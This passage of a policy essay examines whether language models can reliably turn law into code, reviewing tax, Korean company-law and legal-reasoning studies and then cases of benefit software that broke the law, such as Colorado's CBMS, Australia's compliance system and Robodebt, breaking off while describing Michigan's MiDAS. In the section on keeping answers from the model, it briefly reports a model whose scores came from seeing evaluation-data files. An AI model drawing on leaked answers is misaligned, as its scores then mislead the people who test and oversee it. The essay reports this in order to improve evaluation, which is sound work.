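Language models will make it cheaper to meet a requirement that decision rules exist as code only if their mistakes are few or easy to find. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The newest models do very well when someone has already turned the law into precise instructions, but they are less reliable when the answer depends on a provision they weren't given.

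### Tax forms

The best results come from US income tax. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had seven language models turn tax forms and their official instructions into code. Each box that a taxpayer has to calculate became one small function, and a full program ran to more than 10,000 lines. They ran each program on sample returns with a known correct figure for every box, and the model rewrote functions that gave a wrong figure. They then tested the corrected programs on separate returns that accountants had written and the models had never seen. The table gives the share of 2025 returns that each model's code got entirely right.

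| Model | First attempt | After general debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (Medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 needed almost no help, while most of the other models needed a lot. Repair sometimes made results worse, as when general debugging lowered GPT-6's score on 2024 returns from 100% to 86.3%. Having the model write code also worked much better than having it fill in the return itself, which GPT-6 did correctly only 66% of the time even with web search. To indicate the possible savings, Han and colleagues note that the US tax authority's Direct File system cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. That money paid for a working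 public service as well as its rules, so the comparison overstates the savings.

A mistake on a line that everyone uses is easy to spot. GPT-5.5's code got the refund line of the main 2024 form wrong, and every return with a refund failed. Mistakes in rarely used branches are harder to find. The researchers picked 50 boxes at random and tried to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's code always gave the same answer as a reference program. They proved this for 43 boxes and found inputs on which the two programs differed for the other seven. Opus's code was wrong in six of those seven. The reference program was wrong in the other, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

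The sample returns used for repair reached over 90% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches, and the final test returns reached about 73%. A program could therefore score 100% and still contain errors in the branches that no return reached.

The researchers chose forms partly because forms need less legal interpretation than statutes. Government staff had already interpreted the tax code and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers. The study is therefore good evidence about the last step of encoding, turning clear instructions into code, but not about whether the instructions follow the law.

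*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) tested model-written Python code based on the data-breach laws of 13 US states. The code passed 89.4% of the tests, each of which checked whether it had correctly recorded one feature of a provision, such as whether the provision imposed a duty or gave a permission. The tests did not check whether the code would decide cases correctly. Maryland, for example, lets a company delay telling customers about a breach if the police decide that a notice would impede an investigation, and requires the notice once the police say it no longer would. A program has to get both rules and the link between them right to determine when the company must notify customers. With roughly one feature in ten wrong, many such decisions would be wrong.

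### Code that runs and is wrong

Some code that models write doesn't run, perhaps because it lacks a bracket or calls a function that doesn't exist. This is fairly harmless, since the computer reports the error and someone can ask the model to try again. Code that runs but applies the wrong rule produces no error message. If a statute requires averaging and a model writes a month-by-month program, the department will get a clear answer for every claimant, but some will be wrong.

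The three silent errors in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came from GPT-4. In two of them the code placed a duty on the wrong people, and in the third it used the wrong geometry to measure a distance that compliance depended on. In one of the first two, the code's comments described the correct result, so a lawyer who read only the comments would have approved it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. But a study of Korean company law found that newer models can also write code that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

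### What Korean companies reported

Researchers usually grade a model's code against answers from someone who has read the same law, often the researchers themselves. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, from November 2026, instead compares code with what companies said about themselves. Korea gives small and medium-sized enterprises tax, procurement and financing advantages. To qualify, a company must have average revenue over three years below a ceiling for its industry, have assets below 500 billion won, and be independent of larger groups. Listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. The study collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies for 2015 to 2023, one per company per year.

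Korea overhauled the rules in 2015, replacing tests based on employees and capital with the revenue test. A transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. It appears in the addenda at the end of the amending decree, where a reader of the main text would not see it. The study's first rule, written by hand, agreed with 83–86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017 without the transitional provision and 89–90% with it. Applying the 2025 revenue ceilings to all the earlier years changed only 3.5% of decisions about size, so overlooking the addendum mattered more than using the wrong year's ceilings.

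The addendum is also ambiguous. Companies that outgrow the ceilings normally keep their status for another three years. The addendum denies this grace period to the companies it protects, but it is unclear whether it does so only until March 2018 or permanently. The author, who is not a lawyer, read it as permanent. The two readings gave different answers in 189 cases, and the companies' statements supported the author's reading in 130 of them.

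That is a clear majority, but it depends on correcting a small number of errors. Software had extracted the companies' answers from their reports, and an audit found that about 2% of the extracted answers were wrong. Before the author corrected them, the split was nearly even, at 104 to 113. Other evidence also supports the majority reading. Of the nine companies that consistently followed the other reading, eight were repeating the previous year's sentence word for word, which looks more like habit than legal judgement. A practising lawyer agreed with the author, but no court or ministry has decided the question.

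The statements record what companies do, which may differ from what the law requires. Companies assess their own status, and the financial audit doesn't cover this part of the report. If most of them misread a provision, code that applied it correctly would score badly. For example, code that repeated the DWP's mistake about averaging carers' earnings would have matched officials' decisions better than lawful code. In a US tax example from the Korean study, model-written code differed from an established tax calculator by $2 to $52 on some returns because the code followed the steps in the statute and the calculator used an approximation.

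### Why self-graded scores are too high

Four models then wrote the Korean rule in Python: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. The author varied the legal texts they received, and had planned in advance to compare a short list of main articles with a fuller bundle that included the addenda. Neither did better across all four models. Gemini's code had these average scores:

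| Texts supplied | Agreement with the author's rule | Agreement with companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Main articles for the right date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Fuller bundle with addenda | 98.9% | 89.0% |

Gemini's high scores in the middle column show how closely its code matches the author's version of Korean law, which disagrees with 11% of the companies' statements. If the author and the model misread a provision in the same way, the model still gets full marks. The middle column also overstates the usefulness of the fuller bundle, which beats the main articles by 2.1 percentage points against the author's rule but by only 0.6 points against the statements. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because wherever the author's rule is wrong, code that matches it more closely scores worse against the statements.

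Not all of the 11% is legal error. The author examined 60 of the disagreements, and about a third seemed to come from the independence test, which the rule leaves out. About a quarter fitted grace periods that companies had used up before the data began. The 89% is also slightly generous, because the law does not say clearly when the grace period starts and the author picked the start date that fitted the statements better. That choice raised agreement from 87.3% to 89.1%, though it also held up on companies the author had set aside to check it.

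GPT-OSS 120B did much worse than Gemini. Its code agreed with 63.8% of the statements when the model had the fuller bundle and, oddly, with 76.6% when it had no law. The two Claude models' results for the companies that the addendum protected show that finding the right provisions can matter more than writing the code. In 2015, Opus 5.5's code agreed with 93.5% of these companies' statements when the model had the addendum, and with 34.8% when it had only the main articles. Without the addendum, Haiku 5.5's code matched the author's rule in 44% of cases for these companies.

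Gemini's code often gave these companies the right status even without the addendum. Its inputs included whether a company had qualified before 2015, and the code used this fact to start the ordinary three-year grace period. That gives the right answer up to 2017 and, on the author's reading, the wrong one afterwards. When the author removed that fact, agreement with the author's rule on these companies fell from 85.1% to 47.8%. An agency that tested the code only on cases from before 2018 would have found nothing wrong.

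### Exceptions to exceptions

An agency could give a model the law and let it decide each case instead of having it write code. *Confidently Wrong*, from July 2026, argues against this because models lose track of exceptions to exceptions. The paper compares models with its authors' own product, the Eligibility Module, so the authors have an interest in the models doing badly.

The authors wrote 225 cases about two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy. Each model received the rules and the facts of a case and answered yes or no, usually three times, and the majority answer counted. The spacecraft law has this chain:

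1. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt.
3. That exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case.

In code, the whole chain takes one line:

```python
ready = (hours >= 500 and licence) or (age >= 60 and not orbital) or hours >= 1000
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence meets the last condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rejected this person on all three runs in March 2026. GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft cases right, Sonnet 62, Opus 61 and GPT-5-mini 51. The researchers reran Opus's seven failed cases ten more times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. With a prompt that warned about exceptions, Opus wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20 others.

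Most of these failures soon disappeared. In April, with the same prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance cases in March, missed none. Sonnet fell slightly, to 60 on the spacecraft law. Both companies have since released newer models, so the study is weak evidence that today's models fail at exceptions. It is better evidence that an agency can test a model one month and unknowingly rely on a different one the next, whereas code stays the same until someone edits it.

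The Eligibility Module's score of 225 out of 225 means very little, because the module ran the same rules that supplied the correct answers. This is an extreme case of the problem of self-grading raised in the Korean study.

A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. A language model wrote the rules from the published task descriptions, another model call extracted the facts of each case, and the Module applied the rules. The Module got 94.8% of the cases right. It correctly judged whether evidence counts as hearsay in 45 of 47 cases, compared with 39 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Sonnet 4.6. But the authors picked three of the nine tasks, including hearsay, because those tasks suited the product. On the other six, which they drew at random, the Module's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be chance.

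### Three checks for silent errors

An agency can draw test cases for its new code from independent records. If a tribunal has already granted the benefit to someone who earned 1,480, 1,510 and 1,490, the agency can enter those figures, and the month-by-month program will fail the test. Tribunal decisions are fewer than routine ones but make better tests, because routine decisions may repeat the agency's own mistake.

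Some records also depend on judgement that code cannot reproduce. The Korean study looked at German hospitals, which need a minimum number of cases to perform certain operations. Insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Among hospitals below the minimum with no formal exception, the share that kept permission rose from 34% to 64% in one year, after the rules allowed hospitals to cite the pandemic. Code can apply the minimum, but an insurer still has to decide whether its doubts are justified.

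The agency also has to keep the model from seeing the answers. The Korean study discarded a first round of tests because 33 of its 78 logs named files of evaluation data. In one set of cases from that round, the model gave the correct revenue ceiling every time, even though it had not been supplied with the law. When it was run in isolation, it was correct 60% of the time.

An agency can also test a program without knowing the right answer to any particular case, by changing one fact and checking whether the program's answer is still consistent with the first. If an eligible claimant's income falls in one month and nothing else changes, she should still be eligible. A program with a reversed comparison sign would fail this test almost at once. However, both income programs would pass, so the test cannot show which reading of the statute is correct.

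These tests can also reflect the tester's own view of the law. In the Korean study, they flagged five model-written programs, four of which had failed a test based on the author's reading of the disputed addendum. The model then rewrote one of them to pass. Where the old and new versions gave different answers, the companies' statements matched the new version in 215 cases and the old one in 170. On the uncorrected data, the old version had matched more often.

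**Comparing several encodings.** Independent encodings can come from models as well as from separate teams. A search for facts on which the two income programs disagree would soon find someone like the woman with one month at 1,510. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, searched for such disagreements among nine models' encodings of ten provisions of EU law. A language model matched the conditions in each pair of encodings. A constraint solver then listed the facts on which the pair disagreed, and a language model turned some of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

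Among pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one set of facts. One set of facts involved software that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The encodings by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 treated it as banned under the EU's AI Act, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did not. Debugging would not resolve this, because the models disagreed over how far an exception for law enforcement extends, and the European Commission and civil-society groups disagree about that too.

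Another story exposed a plain mistake in Kimi K2.5's encoding of the EU law that protects consumers from unfair contract terms they had no chance to negotiate. The encoding required two conditions for a term to count as not negotiated, when either was enough, so it would have denied protection to a gym member whose contract limited the gym's liability for injuries. GLM-5.1's encoding got that point right, but both encodings contained another error about the same article, which comparing them could not have revealed.

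The method also relies on a language model to match the conditions correctly, and Vernie and Grabmair could check only whether it matched them consistently. Even so, the method seems a good use of code that can be generated cheaply. Hiring programmers to write the study's 90 encodings would have been expensive. The study left 148 stories for lawyers to consider, or about 15 per provision, which is probably far less work than checking every line of nine programs against the law.

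## Benefit systems whose code departed from the law

Supporters of the code requirement expect outsiders to find mistakes in official software sooner if they can read the code. Benefit systems that broke the law for months or years are a better test of this than experiments on encoding, in which the researchers already had the programs and were looking for errors. For each system, we can ask who noticed the error, how long that took, and whether an outsider with the code could have noticed it sooner.

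### Colorado's nine hundred wrong rules

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which works out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other help. By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. These are some of them:

| What the software did | What the law said |
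|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets were above a limit | No federal or state law authorised the limit |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal rules did not allow refusal on this ground |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | Under Colorado law, a drug conviction did not disqualify anyone unless the court had found misuse of food stamps |
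| Ignored phone bills when calculating a household's expenses | Federal rules let households deduct them |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours | Federal law required them to work twenty hours a week |

The last error was in the claimants' favour, but most of the errors Citron describes took benefits away from people. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, up to 11,000 a month. In 2006 the state auditor found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases, though staff may have made some of those errors.

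CBMS only recommended decisions. Officials reviewed and issued each one, but still let through a vast number of mistakes. Citron attributes this partly to the same trust in computers that she finds in hearing officers. When officials noticed a faulty rule, they sometimes entered fictitious data to make the program produce the right result. The state had published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. An outsider who had only the code would therefore have misjudged what some claimants received.

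I expect that a lawyer who handled Medicaid cases every week would have recognised many of the wrong rules, given a readable list of the conditions. But we can't tell from the count of 900 how many outsiders would have found first. Citron took the examples from the state's own notes on its corrections, so somebody had already found these errors. She warns that illegal rules might never be discovered in a system whose failures are less dramatic.

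Finding an error also did not guarantee a quick correction. The problem with cancer patients was public from May 2005, when a newspaper reported it, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007, 22 months later.

Other American systems had similar faults. According to a 2007 class action, California's system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people who were also on Medicare, because they had not completed an annual check that no law required. An audit found that the Texas system wrongly decided four out of six food stamp test cases. In New York City, the menu on which food stamp applicants chose their immigration status had no option for "battered qualifying alien", so immigrants who qualified because they had suffered abuse could not apply. This omission was visible on the screen, so finding it did not require the source code. A federal court ordered the city to correct it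 in 2006.

Colorado has decided to replace CBMS. Independent technical assessments in 2025 found "spaghetti code" so interdependent that even small changes were risky and expensive, according to a case study by Andrés Argüello for the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Adapting the system to a single federal law passed that year would have cost about $60 million. The state estimates that a complete rebuild will cost $140–190 million over three to four years, and concluded that this was safer than modernising the old system.

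Correcting a rule can take more than changing one line of code. Colorado officials could identify a wrong rule in the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) and still be afraid to touch it. A regulator who wants editable code would have to ask how the program is built and who can change it, as well as whether the public can read it. Nobody in Colorado's government had the job of setting the system's direction and challenging its vendor until December 2024, when the state hired its first head of product for CBMS. She proposed spending $4.5 million on 14 technologists, in place of a $10 million plan for 29 project managers who would have written procurement documents.

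### How "must" became "may" in Australia

Australian job seekers have to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people who repeatedly fail to do so. They collect demerits and may enter a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse cancels their payment. They then go four weeks without it and must reapply.

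Under the original law, an official who found no reasonable excuse for that third failure "must" cancel the payment. From 8 April 2022 the law said "may". The government said it made the change because a penalty is sometimes pointless or inappropriate. For example, someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day has broken the rules, but an official might reasonably decide not to penalise them.

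The software did not change. In outline, it went on applying the first of these rules when the law required the second:

```python
# Until April 2022
if third_failure and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel_payment()

# From April 2022
if third_failure and not reasonable_excuse:
    if official_decides_to_cancel():
        cancel_payment()
```

As soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse, the system cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these cancellations were unlawful. It also found that officials never considered the new question, because their procedures, like the code, had not changed. Corrected code would have prompted officials to consider the question, but without retraining they would not have known how to answer it.

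The Ombudsman gives two figures for the number of people affected, which should not simply be added together. The first is 964 people, who received 985 unlawful cancellations under section 42AF(2), the provision that changed from "must" to "may". The department stopped those cancellations on 4 July 2024. The second is 45 people whose payments the system wrongly cancelled after that date under section 42AM, which applies to people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The department did not pause the automatic section 42AM cancellations until 24 September.

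The 45 also include only people affected after the July pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), notes concerns that section 42AM cancellations may have affected others, and cites a Guardian headline that gives a figure of more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. The Ombudsman did not investigate that figure, but if it is accurate, 964 could be a small part of the total.

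Nobody coded the change because the employment department, which had asked for the amendment, believed it only brought the law into line with existing practice. The department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated system worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the effect of the new wording. The lawyers later said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

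Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, came close to catching the mistake. In April 2021 it saw a draft of the bill, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the government introduced the bill a month later.

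The agencies' later checks did not find the error either. The department tested each software release against its business rules, its own account of what the program should do. The Ombudsman could not be sure that anyone tested it against the law. Services Australia had a system for spotting decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Checking code against the British instructions on carers' earnings would have failed for the same reason.

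External lawyers noticed the error in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice on the problem and received a draft in March 2024. It let the cancellations continue until July and made no public announcement when it stopped them. The Ombudsman heard about the problem in late November.

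Published code would have given outsiders a good chance of finding this sooner. Welfare groups were already warning about automation in the framework, and repeated the warning when parliament was considering the amendment. A lawyer at one of them could have compared the new section with the old code and asked where the official's decision was. To settle the matter, the lawyer would also have needed the officials' written procedures, because officials might have been considering the question before they recorded a failure. But the difference between the code and the statute would have been enough to justify asking.

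Other errors in the same system were unrelated to a new law. Two kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone for too long. The department's IT staff found the first in April 2020, when it was nearly two years old, and corrected it in August and September 2023. Those corrections caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. A fourth, present since 2018, put 88 people into the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. Staff found it in 2024 by comparing the business rules with what the system did. An outsider with the business rules and runnable code could have made the same comparison.

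In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the whole system and could give no assurance about the integrity of its decisions. It found that the system had become unstable as the department repeatedly changed it, and that its logic did not match the policy or the law.

By 1 December 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of about A$873,000 in compensation, or roughly A$1,450 each on average. Some of it was for decisions more than three years old. The Ombudsman found the process unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to prove losses that the government had caused. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

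Private companies help job seekers find work and record many of their failures to meet requirements. The follow-up also found that these companies often gave Services Australia too little information to judge whether someone had an excuse. Officials or reviewers overturned a high proportion of the companies' decisions. Software that followed the law exactly would have had to rely on the same poor information.

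### Arkansas home care and Tennessee Medicaid

In the next two cases, claimants had to go to court to find out what the software was doing.

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and elderly people live at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that used about 60 symptoms and conditions to place each person in a category, and everyone in a category got the same number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) describes the change and the lawsuits that followed.

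After Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, two software errors were found. The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The head of the vendor accepted that the company was at fault for the cerebral palsy error.

To find either error, an outsider would have had to compare the vendor's program with the algorithm the state had meant to use, rather than with a statute, because no statute set how many hours a person with cerebral palsy should get. Claimants had neither the program nor the algorithm when their hours fell, but someone with both could have seen the difference in an afternoon by running a made-up person with cerebral palsy through each.

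The errors in the code made the claimants' case more vivid, but Arkansas's use of the algorithm would have been unlawful even if the code had been correct. In May 2018 a state judge barred the state from using the algorithm because it had been adopted without proper public notice. This fits Citron's argument that new rules in software need public comment. A federal judge had separately found that the state's letters did not explain the cuts well enough.

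Tennessee's case was about data as much as rules. In 2019 the state introduced a system, built largely by Deloitte, for deciding Medicaid eligibility, and families who had lost coverage brought a class action in 2020. In August 2024, in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, the federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He found that the system often failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and reached wrong decisions about eligibility. He wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it.

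Reading the code would have helped less here. If a program correctly refuses Medicaid to anyone whose household earns too much, but puts a child in a better-off relative's household by mistake, the eligibility rule will look correct to a reader and pass every test case in which the household is right. To find the fault, an auditor would have to trace real records through the part of the system that assembles them, and privacy law would keep most outsiders from seeing those records. The families found the fault because they knew who lived with them.

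### New Zealand's missing winter payments

New Zealand's troubles in 2026 seem to offer only a partial test of whether staff make fewer mistakes than software when a law changes. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, the country's main public-sector union, blamed the troubles on a law change "processed by real people", but that description fits only half of what happened.

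Since 2 March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development has had to check the circumstances of about 330,000 people a year, and it suspends payments to those who don't return a form in time. The ministry's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) attributes wrongful suspensions to a gap in the legislation and a backlog of forms.

The system was missing the winter heating payment's exemption from suspension. The most detailed account is News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), which the outlet labels as written by AI. It reports that 16,270 pensioners and veterans lost the payment. The union, the Public Service Association, later put the number at 6,270 in its release *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026). That is probably a mistake, since the ministry had already counted 14,862 in August.

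The backlog was a failure of staffing. The ministry expected about a third of the forms to need an official's attention, but around 80% did. As a result, 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 who received supplements, such as help with housing costs, returned the form on time but lost their money because nobody had processed it. At first the ministry could not say how many people were affected, because the information was in individual files, and staff had to go through about 51,000 of them one at a time. The ministry has since repaid everyone affected.

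Automation also contributed to the backlog. According to the bill's explanatory note, as News Wire reported in August, automated decision-making would administer parts of the reviews. The union complains that automatic emails warning of suspension brought in more calls when staff were already overwhelmed. We can't tell from this episode whether people or programs are more reliable, but it shows that a system can wrongly cut off thousands of people without any error in its code, if the code assumes that someone will have read a form by a certain date.

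The winter suspensions followed the law as written, but someone could have tested the new rules before they took effect on the case of a pensioner who had not returned the form, and seen that the heating payment would stop. That would have been a good reason to ask ministers whether they intended it. California and New Zealand both stopped payments because people had not completed an annual check, but California's check existed only in its software, while New Zealand's parliament had enacted its check. The effect on claimants was much the same, so it takes a comparison with the law to show that only California had a programming problem.

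On 30 April, two days after the winter payments began, a member of the ministry's staff spotted the problem without seeing any code. Clients and local MPs' offices raised it too. For three months, officials replied that the system was working as the law required. According to the ministry's review, this answer was "technically correct", but the questions should have prompted someone to check whether the law was carrying out the intended policy. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August.

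### What a reader could have seen

Few of these errors would have been visible to someone who read only the code. An income limit for cancer patients looks like any other Medicaid income limit until the reader checks the law. Australia's automatic cancellation was lawful for almost four years, then became unlawful even though the code had not changed. An auditor could have correctly certified the program in March 2022, but the certification would have been wrong by mid-April.

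A code requirement with only one inspection, before launch, would therefore miss errors like Australia's. A better requirement would have agencies label each rule with the provision it carries out, as some newer coding tools do, and compare the two again whenever parliament amends that provision. A label reading "section 42AF(2)" on the line that cancelled payments would have given somebody a reason to check that line in 2022. The check would have helped only if that person believed the change from "must" to "may" mattered, and the department did not believe it did.

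The dates also show how much of the delay better inspection could have removed:

| Error | Time before someone noticed | Time from then until the agency acted |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado: limits for cancer patients | At most 8 months | 22 months, to correct the rule |
| Australia: too long in the Penalty Zone (first error) | 21 months | More than 3 years, to correct the code |
| Australia: cancellation without a decision | 17 months | Almost 10 months, to stop cancelling |
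| New Zealand: winter payments | 2 days after payments began | 3½ months, for senior leaders to learn the full extent |

Published code can directly shorten only the first of these delays. It might have spared many of the 964 Australians four weeks without money, because nobody inside the government was looking for the error and several outside groups would gladly have looked. It would have done much less for Colorado's cancer patients, because a newspaper had already reported their problem and the pressure of publicity was not enough. A regulator that wants published code to protect claimants should also set a deadline for answering a reported error and give someone outside the agency the power to suspend the rule in the meantime.

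## Benefit systems that carried out an unlawful or harsh rule

Arkansas miscoded cerebral palsy by mistake, but other benefit systems worked as the agencies running them intended, and the harm came from the rules those agencies had chosen. An auditor who compared one of these programs with the department's instructions would have approved it. Publishing the code might still have helped outsiders see and challenge the rule. But many critics understood these rules without seeing any code, and officials continued to defend the rules.

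### A year's income divided by 26

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2016 to 2020 the government ran a debt recovery scheme, Robodebt, that used yearly income instead. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13. Robodebt spread the year's total evenly:

```python
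yearly_income = 13 * 2000 + 13 * 0    # 26000
assumed = yearly_income / 26          # 1000 in every fortnight
```

This person truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation shows income of A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the department appears to have overpaid A$500 a fortnight and would demand A$6,500 that the person never owed.

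Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) reports that the department's own data showed fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable incomes. Averaging is lawful in some places, as the British rules for carers show, so someone who saw only the line of code that divides by 26 could not tell whether it broke the law.

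Bad estimates did more harm because officials did not have to check them, and the person who received the letter had to disprove them. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes letters that did not explain the calculation, state the period in question or give a phone number. Anyone who ignored several notices lost the chance to contest the debt. The website had a long, legalistic page, with text at the end explaining that clicking "Next" meant admitting the overpayment. The government then took people's tax refunds and used private collectors to recover the rest.

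Carney identifies three legal faults: the department relied on averages, reversed the burden of proof and failed to apply the correct standard of proof. Together, these faults left it with no real evidence for the debts. The Federal Court made orders to this effect in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019.

Officials raised about 20,000 debts a year before Robodebt, which raised 20,000 a week and eventually 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 took the cost to about A$2.4 billion. A court approved the latest settlement in June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The class action's funder has since gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court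 over payout*, 2026).

About 125,000 people are due compensation that will be tax-free and won't count in income tests (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the necessary law in September (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without it, compensation for being assessed on income they never earned might have reduced some people's benefits again.

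### What officials already knew

Evidence to a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), showed that lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. An outside law firm gave similar advice in 2018, which the department left as a draft.

Compliance staff also reported problems in early 2016, according to Moynihan, and told the national media that the government was imposing debts without proof. In December of that year, the Australian Council of Social Service, a national welfare group, asked the government to suspend the scheme. The Ombudsman and two Senate inquiries examined the scheme, but it continued, partly because its managers judged it by the money it saved.

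Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions. The tribunal ruled against Robodebt about 210 times, and the government never appealed. The tribunal's first level sat in private and did not publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have produced a public ruling. Carney argues, citing the Royal Commission, that the government deliberately avoided appeals so that it would not have to apply an adverse ruling to everyone.

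Senior officials would therefore have learned nothing new from a published formula, but it would have helped the people who received the letters. Someone who saw the division by 26 would have understood why the debt was wrong and which payslips would disprove it. A lawyer could also have shown that the same calculation lay behind hundreds of thousands of debts, instead of arguing over a single client's records. A test case would probably have come sooner.

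Publishing the code alone seems less likely to have ended the scheme, because averaging was publicly known by 2017. The department's legal advice and the tribunal's rulings might have been more damaging than the code, because they would have shown the public that officials had been told the scheme was unlawful. A 2024 law allows the new Administrative Review Tribunal to publish anonymised reasons for its decisions even when it sits in private. The tribunal had finalised more than 4,300 social security cases by June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

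### What the Royal Commission asked for

The commission made 57 recommendations, two of which concern automated decisions in general. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It also said that agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make "business rules and algorithms" available for independent experts to scrutinise. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects and their fairness.

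The commission asked for something close to disclosure of the code in use, but not for runnable code or published test cases. Robodebt would have been easy to open to experts. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid", and a patient reader can follow that kind of program.

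The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, 56 by its count, at least in principle. Parliament has since revived the Administrative Review Council, which can inquire into problems across a whole system. In 2025 it also gave the Ombudsman more access to agency records and required agency staff to help with investigations. Three years after the commission reported, Parliament has not enacted the framework for automation, including the requirement to make business rules available to experts. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024, and in July 2026 the government promised to develop a framework.

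The consultation paper asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about business processes. Carney considers this the wrong question in welfare, and wants anyone to be able to get the code on request. If no supplier will sell software on those terms, Carney wants the government to build its own, even if that costs more. Carney also notes that the Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt but kept doubts about its legality out of published reports. This is a good reason to prefer public access to confidential inspection, since an inspector who wants to stay on good terms with the government may find a fault and not disclose it.

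### Michigan's unanswered questions

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how the system turned a mismatch in the records into a finding of fraud:

1. It averaged a claimant's earnings for a quarter over the weeks in that quarter and looked for differences from the weekly earnings the claimant had reported.
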